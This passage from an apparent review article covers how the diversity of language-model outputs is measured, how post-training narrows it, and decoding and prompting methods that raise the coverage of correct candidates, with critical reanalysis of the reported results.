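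Programs can be compared more objectively. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) run programs on the same inputs and treat two as equivalent if they produce the same output every time. This test ignores method, so two sorting programs count as one even if they use different algorithms.

Lee and colleagues counted methods by having an LLM judge, GPT-5.2, group correct solutions by approach. The judge sorted up to eight solutions at a time, then sorted one representative from each group in a second pass. With early prompts, the judge separated solutions that differed only in notation or formatting, so the final prompt told it to merge groups when in doubt.

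If the judge sorts M correct solutions into groups of sizes $n_1, n_2, \ldots$, the expected number of approaches among N of them is

$$\sum_i \left[1 - \binom{M-n_i}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}\right].$$

Each term is the chance that at least one of the N solutions comes from group i. On problems with at least three known approaches, sixteen correct solutions from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B covered about 2.0 approaches on average, and sixteen from the smaller Qwen2.5-3B covered about 2.3.

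### Do the measures agree with people?

Lee and colleagues collected human judgements on 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 mathematics problems. For each pair, two of 17 annotators decided independently whether the solutions used the same approach. They agreed on 64 pairs, and the researchers settled the other 16. Agreement was 91% in algebra but 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so even people find the distinction hard in some areas.

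N-gram and cosine distance both made mistakes in both directions, which Lee and colleagues trace to two confounds. The first is shared scaffolding, meaning material that most correct solutions contain whatever their approach, such as the restated problem and the format of the final answer. They estimated this overlap by counting how many of the other correct solutions contained each word, and the median overlap across problems was 61%. Both measures were much worse at recognising different approaches on problems with more overlap.

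The second confound is paraphrase. The researchers rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. These small changes pushed solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches.

A larger test asked whether a measure could rank two sets of four solutions by the number of approaches they contained. One set, $S_{\text{high}}$, always covered one more approach than the other, $S_{\text{low}}$. For a measure D, the concordance is the share of B comparisons that it gets right:

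$$C(D) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}\big[D(S_{\text{high}}^{(b)}) > D(S_{\text{low}}^{(b)})\big].$$

The test used 500 comparisons per problem, in three tiers: sets of solutions with one approach against sets with two, two against three, and three against four. The measures tested included n-gram distance, Self-BLEU, cosine distance and two measures designed for mathematics. One counts distinct equations, and the other, Reasoning Path Divergence, splits solutions into steps and compares the steps' embeddings. All the measures did well in the first tier and much worse in the other two. Lee and colleagues conclude that the measures can show whether a set is varied at all, but not how varied it is.

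Part of that drop comes from the design of the test. Four solutions form six pairs. Going from one approach to two raises the number of pairs with different approaches from zero to four, but each later step adds only one. Even a fairly good measure of distance would therefore do worse in the later tiers.

Comparing single pairs avoids the problem, but the measures were still unreliable. Cosine distance did worst on solutions from each of the three models, and Reasoning Path Divergence did no better than counting shared two-word sequences.

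The concordance test used the LLM judge's groups as the correct answer, so its accuracy depends on the judge's. The judge matched the final human labels on 68 of the 80 pairs (85%), including 62 of the 64 on which the annotators had agreed but only 6 of the 16 they had disputed. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also reached 85%, matching the labels on 57 of the clear pairs and 11 of the disputed ones. Both judges are good at recognising clearly different methods, but their counts are less reliable where people also disagree. The paper's conclusions were the same with either judge.

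These results concern mathematics, where correct solutions share a lot of text. For open-ended answers, no one has validated a measure on the kinds of prompts and at the scale that current studies use, according to *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. One of its experiments shows how far two measures can diverge. Telling models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled the number of dimensions over which the embeddings spread, from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of ideas, which the paper calculates from entropy, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be chance. (Many of the poets' metaphors fitted no recurring idea, so that count may be too low.)

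### How alike are current models' answers?

The best-known evidence of repetition comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers per prompt from each of 25 models at temperature 1. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among one model's answers to a prompt was above 0.8. Answers paired at random from the whole collection had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2.

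That comparison makes 0.8 look extreme because answers to different prompts differ in topic, vocabulary and format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* used a stricter baseline of answer pairs that respond to the same prompt with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, using a sampling method meant to increase variety. Models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes its random pairs as only a reference for the scale.

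Labeling answers by content shows how alike they are more clearly than similarity scores do. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two visible clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". For the later paper, a language model labeled 2,150 of the original project's answers. Of these, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned anything to do with weaving. The rest used dozens of rarer comparisons.

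A newer group of 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used the river metaphor in 81% of answers about time. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics, but the average similarity of answers across all twelve was 0.805, so the problem persisted in newer models.

Neither paper shows that models are more repetitive than people. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and human writers might favour it too. The critics tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of what the crowd workers submitted.

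### Do different models give different answers?

A developer could draw candidates from several models, which would help most if each model tended to produce different ideas. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between answers from different models. Two answers to the same prompt would score at the lower end of that range even if their ideas differed.

Their other evidence, that different models give similar answers, is more convincing. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases in an advertisement for phone cases, and two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a social media page. The 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight models on average. They would all come from one model if models had nothing in common, and from about 22 if models were interchangeable. An average of eight suggests that models overlap a lot but still differ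 in some ways.

Liu and colleagues tested directly whether pooling helps. Their measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers in a set and divides by the highest possible total:

$$\frac{\sum_{a \in \text{distinct}(A)} \text{quality}(a)}{\text{maximum total for a set of the same size}}.$$

One study compared 18 open models on sets of 50 answers. On 1,000 prompts from real users, the best single model scored 23.8%, and taking half the answers from each of the two best models raised the score to 25.6%. On a smaller, hand-picked set of prompts, pooling lowered the score from 47.0% to 45.6%.

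Choosing the best model for each prompt with hindsight gave much higher scores, 33.0% and 59.6%. Some of that gain is luck, because the highest of 18 noisy scores is usually an overestimate. A program that learned to choose a model before seeing any answers reached 26.3% on the real users' prompts, compared with 23.8% for the best single model. So which model gives the most varied good answers depends on the prompt, but combining models at random or by reputation adds little.

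### Why do the answers resemble one another?

A base model, which has learned only to continue text, usually gives more varied answers than the assistant that developers make from it through further training, called post-training. In an early experiment that Shypula and colleagues describe, Kirk and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarise text. The models trained with RLHF wrote summaries that varied less in wording and meaning than those from models trained only to imitate example summaries (supervised fine-tuning).

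RLHF is not the only cause of reduced diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after every training stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average cosine distance between them. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

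| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips the first two stages | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity while imitating about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources and lost less at that stage. This suggests that the breadth of the examples matters, although the comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model. Reinforcement learning alone left embedding diversity almost intact. It may still have reduced the number of approaches, as Lee and colleagues found in mathematics, since cosine distance often misses such a loss.

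After post-training, the Think model's stories varied more in wording but less in meaning. A measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average cosine distance, which measures difference in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who checked only the wording would have concluded that post-training made the stories more diverse.

### The preference for typical text

Another explanation concerns the people who compare answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators prefer familiar text even when it is no better, which they call typicality bias. They model the reward as

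$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model, and a positive $\alpha$ means that annotators favour text the base model finds likely.

The estimates of $\alpha$, 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, come from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair were equally correct, but annotators tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful. The answers may have differed in other ways, though. For example, the more typical one may also have been clearer.

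The bias matters because of what RLHF does with ties. Putting this reward into the RLHF objective gives the best possible policy as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

If $\alpha$ is zero, equally good answers keep the proportions they had in the base model. If $\alpha$ is positive, the exponent is above 1, which has the same effect among these answers as lowering the temperature.

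Suppose the base model writes one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. With $\alpha$ = 0.57 and $\beta$ = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and the first joke's share rises to 94%. However, the HelpSteer test used log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. If annotators respond to average log-likelihood per token, the exponent for answers of 100 tokens is only about 1.06, and the share rises to 61%. The test is good evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't show how much narrowing it causes.

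Olmo 3 Think also lost most of its diversity before any preference training, so typicality bias can't be the whole explanation. Narrowing isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models vary too much on some datasets.

Replacing human annotators with LLM judges may not remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that such judges prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which text the model prefers as a judge.

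Post-training doesn't seem to erase the less typical answers. *Verbalized Sampling* asked models for several answers in one reply, each with an estimated probability, instead of repeatedly asking for one. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes during sampling can't solve the problem alone, but the change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning.

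### Counting only good answers

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which, after alignment, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The model has improved on any of these questions where the shared meaning is the true answer.

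Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by measuring diversity first among all answers and then among correct ones. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, only 38% of the fall in diversity after post-training remained among correct answers, so most of the lost diversity was among wrong answers. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow exact instructions about format, 83% remained, so post-training had mostly narrowed the range of correct answers.

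Shypula and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about post-training by putting quality into the measure itself. Effective semantic diversity, in its simplest form, is the number of distinct valid answers divided by the number of answers sampled:

$$\frac{\big|\{S(y_k) : V(y_k) = 1\}\big|}{K}.$$

Here K is the number of answers, $V(y_k)$ is 1 if answer k is valid, and $S(y_k)$ is its meaning. The test covered 108 open-ended programming tasks, with 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned an output for every test input, and its meaning was the list of those outputs.

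In one comparison, models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning on preferences had much lower diversity by embedding distance than versions of the same models that had only supervised fine-tuning. The preference-tuned models' valid programs also duplicated one another more often, but their effective semantic diversity was higher because many more of their programs were valid.

The main comparison used a pairwise version of the measure, which is flawed because it counts a working program and a broken one as different. A set in which half the programs fail and the rest are identical therefore scores about 0.5, the same as a set of working programs in which half the pairs differ.

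Shypula and colleagues scored pairs of stories written for 100 creative-writing prompts by multiplying the dissimilarity of the two stories by the quality of each, so a bad story added little. Preference-tuned models again scored higher. But the score can rise even as the stories become more alike. For example, if the quality of both stories rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and their dissimilarity falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the score rises from 0.20 to 0.26. The results support the claim that preference-tuned models give more useful variety per sample, but not that their good answers differ more from one another.

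Post-training can thus narrow the range of good answers and still put more distinct good answers into a small candidate set. Suppose 30% of one model's answers are valid and spread evenly over 100 ideas, while 90% of a second model's answers are valid but spread over only 20. The formula for distinct ideas gives these expected numbers.

| Answers sampled | Distinct valid ideas, first model | Distinct valid ideas, second model |
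|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| 32 | 9.2 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 26.0 | 19.8 |

The second model leads until about 70 answers, by which point further samples add almost no new ideas. Shypula and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt, so a preference-tuned model that led in their experiment could still fall behind in a much larger candidate set.

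## Does making candidates differ raise the chance that a good one is among them?

To get more variety than a model gives by default, a developer can change how tokens are sampled, steer the answers apart in embedding space, alter the model's internal computation, or ask for different ideas before asking for answers. Researchers judge these methods mainly by coverage. They usually compare methods at the same number of answers, although some methods use several times more computation per answer than others.

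### Choosing less likely tokens

Raising the temperature takes no extra compute, but it doesn't always raise coverage. Wang, Chen and colleagues, whose theorem links prompt variety to coverage, sampled 100 programs per problem from GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks. Coverage generally rose as they raised the temperature from 0 to 1.4. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) found that coverage fell at a higher temperature with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. Eight programs per problem covered 48.2% of HumanEval at a temperature of 0.6 and only 33.5% at 1.

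Both results fit the trade-off between spread and average quality. One badly chosen token can break a program, a weak model gives bad tokens more probability, and a set of eight can contain fewer failures than a set of 100 and still include a good candidate. The best setting also depends on the task. In *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025) sampled 25 answers per question at a temperature of 1.5. This worked fairly well on a set of reasoning puzzles (77.5% coverage) and badly on a set of mathematics problems (71.2%).

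Beam search replaces chance with a search for probable text. At every step, the program extends each of its b unfinished answers, called beams, with every possible next token and keeps the b most probable results. The finished answers tend to share almost all their text. Diverse beam search divides the beams into groups that take turns, and it penalises a group for repeating what earlier groups have just written. In a simple version, the score for adding token v to group g's unfinished answer y is

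$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y) - \lambda\, n_g(v),$$

where $n_g(v)$ is the number of times earlier groups chose v at the same position and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

A group can avoid this penalty by having "Thus" where another group has "So". Shi and colleagues print five answers from a closely related method, determinantal beam search, which picks beams as a set to minimize overlap between their short word or character sequences. The answers are to a question about how much a farmer earns from selling duck eggs. The first three are almost word for word the same, and one of the few changes is from "So" to "Thus".

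The coverage results for diverse beam search conflict. Li and colleagues found that, with eight programs per problem, it covered 33.5% of HumanEval, far below the 48.2% from ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Shi and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen-2.5-3B, and mostly different tasks, and found that diverse beam search often came second to their own method.

Technical failures may explain some of the bad results for beam methods. On one easy problem about the fabric needed for a robe, 57% of the answers from determinantal beam search were correct, compared with 97% from ordinary sampling. Shi and colleagues attribute the errors to unsound reasoning, but the two wrong answers they print contain correct reasoning and stop before giving the total.

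### Enumerating answers without repeats

A program can also guarantee that no two answers are the same text. Many samplers already discard very unlikely tokens, for example those with a probability below 0.05. The remaining choices form a tree in which each path from the root is a possible answer. Li and colleagues explore this tree in order instead of sampling from it:

1. The program writes the greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step, and records each position where another token was also allowed.
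2. It finds the untried branch with the highest probability, counting from the start of the answer.
3. It takes that branch, completes the answer greedily, and returns to step 2.

With Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and eight programs per problem, this method raised coverage on HumanEval to 52.4%, from 47.6% when sampling from the same tree. With two other rules for discarding tokens, the gains were 5.5 and 6.7 points. The method also saves computation, because answers that begin the same way can share the computation for that part.

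The method seems to raise the quality of individual answers as well as remove duplicates, whereas a higher temperature increases variety but lowers quality. Avoiding repeats is probably not the main reason for the gain, because coverage still rose from 32.9% to 38.4% with only two programs per problem, where repeats can do little harm. The enumerated answers also had higher probabilities than the sampled ones, and in a test on school mathematics, more probable answers were more accurate.

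Answers that differ by one token can still be near-duplicates, so the program abandons a branch if ten tokens in a row match an earlier continuation. Li and colleagues found that over 85% of the abandoned branches would have reached the same final answer.

### Steering answers apart in embedding space

Shi and colleagues compared embeddings during generation to produce answers that differ in meaning. Their method, Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding (SemDiD), runs one group of beams for each answer it returns.

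1. The first group holds a single greedy answer, which serves as a benchmark for quality.
2. Each beam in the other groups writes several continuations of up to about ten tokens, stopping early at punctuation. One token hardly changes an embedding, so the program compares longer pieces.
3. A small embedding model, E, converts each unfinished answer y into a vector. Every group has its own direction, $d_g$. The program makes it from a random vector by removing any part that points along the earlier groups' directions, which leaves all the directions at right angles. A continuation scores well if it moves away from the prompt x in its group's direction:

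$$S_{\text{dir}} = \cos\big(E(y) - E(x),\; d_g\big).$$

4. A continuation loses points for being close to the nearest answer from another group:

$$S_{\text{rep}} = -\max_{g' \ne g}\; E(y)\cdot E(y_{g'}).$$

5. The diversity score shifts from the first term to the second over the first ten steps:

$$S_{\text{div}} = (1-\alpha_t)\,S_{\text{dir}} + \alpha_t\, S_{\text{rep}}, \qquad \alpha_t = \min(1, t/10).$$

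6. A quality score Q comes from the token probabilities, with a discount for tokens late in a sentence or answer, which are easier to predict. The program discards any continuation whose quality falls below a floor, $\epsilon = \gamma \min_i Q(y^1_i)$, where $y^1_i$ is the greedy answer at step i. By default $\gamma$ is 0.25, so the floor is a quarter of the greedy answer's lowest quality.
7. The program ranks the surviving continuations by $Q' S_{\text{div}}/(Q' + S_{\text{div}})$, where $Q'$ is the quality above the floor. This number is small if either part is small. Each group keeps its best few beams and finally returns its best answer.

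The random directions give each group an arbitrary preference at the start, when all the answers are still short and have similar embeddings. Without the random directions, average coverage with 25 answers fell from 74.2% to 72.1%. Without the repulsion between groups, it fell to 71.5%.

In the main test, which used Qwen-2.5-3B on nine benchmarks, SemDiD had higher coverage than the other ways of generating answers. With 25 answers, the gain ranged from 1.4 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, to 5.2 points on MMLU-Pro+, a set of harder exam questions.

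A further experiment varied the number of groups while keeping the total number of answers at ten. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, coverage was 84.3% when one group returned all ten answers, 94.5% when five groups returned two each, and 94.8% when ten groups returned one each. Coverage was clearly higher with several groups than with one, although running more groups also took more computation.

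The benchmarks gave every method the same number of answers, but not the same amount of computation. Shi and colleagues put SemDiD's computation at about three times that of diverse beam search, and ordinary sampling uses less computation than either. With three beams per group and three continuations per beam, each guided group in SemDiD generates about nine tokens for every token in its final answer. By the paper's formula for computation, 25 SemDiD answers require about as much generation as 217 ordinary samples (24 guided groups at nine each, plus the greedy answer).

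Shi and colleagues argue that ordinary sampling would need many more answers to match SemDiD's variety. That may be right, but their coverage comparison gave ordinary sampling 25 answers, not 217. SemDiD's waiting time grows less than its computation because its groups run in parallel. It takes 25% to 35% longer than diverse beam search.

In their ablation on GSM8K, which used ten groups of three beams, coverage rose from 87.3% with one continuation per beam to 93.8% with four. With one continuation, the program has almost nothing to choose between, so steering has little effect. The rise therefore combines the benefits of steering and of generating four times as much text.

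Another test examined the effect of diversity apart from the details of SemDiD. Shi and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each problem in GSM8K and a set of reasoning puzzles, then kept 25. One method kept the 25 most probable answers. The other grouped the answers into 25 clusters by their embeddings and kept the most probable answer from each. Clustering reached 95% coverage, compared with 92% for the most probable answers. When the researchers kept only three answers, clustering's advantage was 3 to 4 points.

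The baseline is weak because a model's most probable answers are likely to resemble one another. Keeping 25 answers at random would have been a better comparison, since it takes no more compute than sampling only 25. A developer with a reliable verifier could also check all 100.

One of the problems, about arranging a marching band in rows, shows how clustering can help for a reason other than variety. Of 100 answers, 22 were correct, and nine of the ten clusters contained at least one of them. Taking the most probable answer from each cluster gave a set of ten with five correct answers. Ten random answers would have included 2.2 correct ones on average, and at least one 93% of the time. Since nearly every cluster contained a correct answer, most of the improvement probably came from choosing the most probable answer in each.

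Larger distances between embeddings don't guarantee different methods either. SemDiD's answers averaged a cosine distance of 0.37, compared with 0.24 for ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1. Yet all five of its printed answers to the duck-egg question subtract the eggs used from the eggs laid and multiply by the price. They differ in layout and in how much they explain.

### Changing the model's computation

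The methods so far change only what happens to a model's output. *Architectural Sampling* (Singh, Marjit and colleagues, 2026) changed the model's internal computation. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives. Singh and colleagues took three neighbouring layers near the start of the stack and ran the input through them two or four times before continuing as usual. Four choices of layers and two repeat counts gave eight altered versions of a model, which together with the normal version produced nine answers per question.

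Across five models and twelve benchmarks of questions about images, coverage with the altered versions was on average 6.58 points higher than with nine ordinary samples at the same temperature. The two methods used nearly the same amount of computation, equivalent to 10.5 ordinary passes for the altered versions and nine for the ordinary samples. The answers from the altered versions also shared less wording, with a Self-BLEU diversity of 0.51 compared with 0.22.

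Many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and coverage means little there because random guesses often include the right answer. If a question has four options, N random guesses include the right one with probability $1 - 0.75^N$, which is 92.5% for nine guesses. On MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark, the altered versions of Qwen3-VL-8B raised coverage from 58.9% to 82.7%. If each question has four options, both figures are below the 92.5% expected from nine random guesses. Running layers more often than in training may partly confuse a model and so make it try more options.

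Two of the benchmarks ask for a count of objects, which is harder to guess by chance. On these, the gains averaged 3.6 and 1.2 points across the five models. Ordinary sampling already covered at least 94.6% of the questions on the second, so there was little room for improvement. The method probably raises coverage, but by less than the headline average suggests.

The same objection applies to some of SemDiD's results. Twenty-five random guesses would include the correct answer to more than 99.9% of four-option questions, while SemDiD's candidates included it for 82.4% of ARC-Challenge. SemDiD's largest gain, on MMLU-Pro+, also came from multiple-choice questions. Its results on mathematics problems are more informative because the model has to produce the answer itself.

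### Planning before writing code

Paraphrases of one bad plan all fail together, so another approach is to vary the plan. An early and influential test came from Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*. Their simpler method, IdeaSearch, asks a model to describe a solution in words and then, in a separate request, to turn the description into a program. Their main method, PlanSearch, builds many descriptions from a small stock of hints:

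1. The model lists about three to six observations about the problem.
2. The program forms every combination of at most two observations, including the empty one. Four observations give 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 combinations.
3. For each combination, the model derives new observations, and the program combines these in the same way. If there are four each time, the result is 11 × 11 = 121 combinations.
4. The model writes a plan for each combination. It then supposes that the plan is wrong, criticises it and writes another, which makes 242 plans.
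5. The model turns each plan into pseudocode and then into Python.

This produced about 300 to 400 programs per problem. Many of the observations may be false, but this doesn't reduce coverage as long as some combination of them leads to a correct program.

The test used programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench that appeared between May and September 2024. The table gives coverage with 200 programs per problem.

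| Model | Ordinary sampling | IdeaSearch | PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.3% | 59.4% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 70.4% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 53.2% | 65.9% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.6% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 90.8% | 91.2% | 91.3% |

The abstract compares 77.0% with 60.6%, a gap of 16.4 points, but those figures come from different models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, PlanSearch raised coverage from 55.6% to 77.0%, a gain of 21.4 points. IdeaSearch, which writes down a single idea first and doesn't use the system of combinations, achieved about two thirds of that gain.

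The last row is the most relevant to current models. PlanSearch added only half a point to the coverage of o1-mini, an early reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models may already do much of the planning that PlanSearch makes other models do. Ordinary sampling had also already solved nine in ten problems, and the remaining ones may have been too hard for the model.

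To test whether success depends on the plan, Wang, Cassano and colleagues took 75 problems that GPT-4o-mini solved only some of the time. The model wrote five plans for each problem and 25 programs for each plan. Once they fixed the plan, success rates moved towards 0% or 100%, meaning that some plans usually led to correct programs and others almost never did.

How a developer divides a fixed number of samples among plans affects the chance of getting a correct program. Suppose one plan in five always leads to a correct program and the rest never do. Twenty-five programs, each from a new plan, include a correct one 99.6% of the time. Five programs from each of five plans include one only 67% of the time, although each program has the same 20% chance of being correct in both cases.

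But ordinary sampling also starts afresh each time, so this result doesn't explain why PlanSearch does better. To do better, it has to find good plans that the model would otherwise rarely choose. A related experiment suggests that such plans are worth finding. Wang, Cassano and colleagues converted correct programs into short descriptions and gave these to GPT-4o-mini as hints, and even a ten-token description raised its accuracy considerably.

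The study also measured the diversity of ideas as the share of program pairs that GPT-4o-mini classified as using different ideas. Across models and methods, higher diversity scores went with larger relative gains from generating 200 programs instead of one.

Part of this correlation may come from how relative gain is calculated. Suppose a method solves 60% of problems with 200 programs. If a single program succeeds 40% of the time, the relative gain is 50%. If the method lowers that single-program rate to 30%, the relative gain rises to 100% even though the method solves no more problems. PlanSearch lowered the success rate of single programs for several models, so the correlation overstates how much diversity helps.

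Comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions gives further evidence that post-training removes some variety. The tuned versions did much better with one program per problem, but with enough programs the base versions often caught up or overtook them. This happened for all three pairs of models on two benchmarks of short programming tasks, though only for the DeepSeek pair on LiveCodeBench. Real models can therefore behave as in the earlier example of distinct valid ideas, where the narrower but more reliable model led only at first.

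### Changing the prompt

PlanSearch sends many requests to the model before it writes any code. A cheaper option is to add something different to the prompt each time. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested how closely the addition should relate to the question. They gave GPT-4o-mini mathematics and programming problems with one of five kinds of text added and sampled 40 solutions per problem:

- ideas from an unrelated subject, such as flavours for baking
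- ideas about learning or knowledge that had only a loose connection to the task
- ideas for solving the problem itself
- a rephrased version of the question
- an exact copy of the question

Coverage was highest with ideas for solving the problem. Unrelated ideas and exact copies did not raise it and sometimes lowered it. This agrees with the dispersion and fidelity conditions in the paper's theorem.

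A second experiment compared additions to the prompt that don't depend on the question, using 100 programs for each task in MBPP. Coverage was 82.1% with no addition, 81.6% with nonsense verse, 82.6% with a sentence giving the model a role such as "mentor", and 89.9% with advice on how to solve problems. Merely changing the words around a question therefore had almost no effect on coverage. The advice helped, but this may partly be because it improved every attempt, not because it varied.

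The experiments with problem-specific ideas better separate those two explanations. GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions, and the ideas came from GPT-4o-mini, the older GPT-3.5-turbo, or a group of four models. The table shows coverage with 100 answers.

| Source of the ideas | MMLU-Pro | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 73.0% | 90.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 80.0% | 74.0% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini itself | 83.5% | 76.0% | 93.3% |
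| Four models | 87.0% | 79.0% | 95.1% |

Wang, Chen and colleagues report best relative gains of 10.8%, 8.2% and 4.7%, which correspond to 8.5, 6.0 and 4.3 percentage points. The 4.3-point gain is on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, so it amounts to seven more problems. The MMLU-Pro result deserves less weight than the others because its questions have at most about ten options, and 100 random guesses would include nearly every option.

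Adding three other models to GPT-4o-mini as sources of ideas raised coverage on all three benchmarks. One of the three, GPT-3.5-turbo, gave less useful ideas on its own, and the other two were small open models. This suggests that the variety of ideas helped, not just their quality. On HumanEval, with GPT-3.5-turbo supplying the ideas, coverage was also noticeably higher when the prompts drew on 50 or 100 ideas than when they all contained the same one.

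Varying the advice in the prompt also helped at every temperature tested. The best result with varied advice was 2.6% above the best result from adjusting temperature alone.

*GuidedSampling* (Handa, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) combines planning with varied prompts. The model first lists theorems or concepts that might help with the problem, naming each one after seeing those already listed, until it has enough or runs out. It then writes the same number of solutions for each concept. An even split is best when the developer doesn't know which prompt will work.

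When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 100 programs for each HumanEval problem by ordinary sampling, a larger model identified an average of only 2.75 different concepts per problem. Listing concepts first raised coverage with 50 solutions by about 21.6% on average across benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The models tested had only about three billion parameters and may benefit more from hints than larger models would.

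Handa and colleagues give an example of a model that seems to rely too heavily on one bad approach. When asked for the largest value of $(x-y)/(x^4+y^4+6)$, the model used the AM-GM inequality (the average of non-negative numbers is at least their geometric mean) in 892 of 1,000 ordinary solutions. These solutions consistently gave a wrong answer. With GuidedSampling, only 77 of 1,000 solutions used the inequality.

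But AM-GM does solve this problem. Write $s = x - y$ and consider positive s. Then $x^4 + y^4 \ge s^4/8$, so the fraction is at most $8s/(s^4+48)$. By AM-GM,

$$s^4 + 16 + 16 + 16 \ge 32s,$$

so the fraction is at most 1/4, a value it reaches at x = 1 and y = −1. The model had chosen a suitable theorem and used it badly. The name of a theorem is thus only a rough label for an approach, and a developer who discouraged AM-GM would also have discouraged a correct solution.

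Handa and colleagues also work out when a suggested concept makes a solution more likely to be correct. Let $P_r$ be the chance that the model suggests a relevant concept, and suppose that a relevant concept multiplies the chance of success by at least k. If irrelevant concepts never lead to a correct solution, the method is sure to help when

$$P_r > \frac{1}{k}.$$

If a relevant concept triples the chance of success, more than a third of the suggestions must be relevant. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reportedly could fail to meet this condition on programming tasks.

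This condition concerns the accuracy of the average solution, not variety, so a method that meets it would help even a developer who sampled only one solution. A method can still raise coverage over a whole benchmark without meeting the condition, if it makes the model slightly less likely to solve easy problems but lets it solve some that it had never solved before.

### What the added coverage costs

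Differences in ideas raise coverage more reliably than differences in wording, as long as the ideas are relevant to the problem. Rephrased questions, nonsense verse and assigned roles changed coverage little. Relevant ideas and separate plans gave the largest gains on tasks that a model can't solve by guessing. Lee and colleagues also found that sets with more approaches had higher coverage. Distance between embeddings is an intermediate case, because it sometimes reflects a new method and sometimes only a new layout.

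Making candidates differ often makes the average answer worse. When a model's usual plan is right, a candidate that follows another plan is likely to be wasted. Wang, Cassano and colleagues found that PlanSearch often reduced the success rate of a single program, and on LiveCodeBench it had no clear advantage until there were at least four programs per problem. A higher temperature can also lower the average, but by adding errors to good and bad plans alike. Enumeration is an exception, since it seems to have improved the average answer.

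More varied answers can also cost more to produce. On hard problems, where the chance of success p is small, coverage depends almost entirely on p multiplied by the number of draws:

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1 - e^{-pN}.$$

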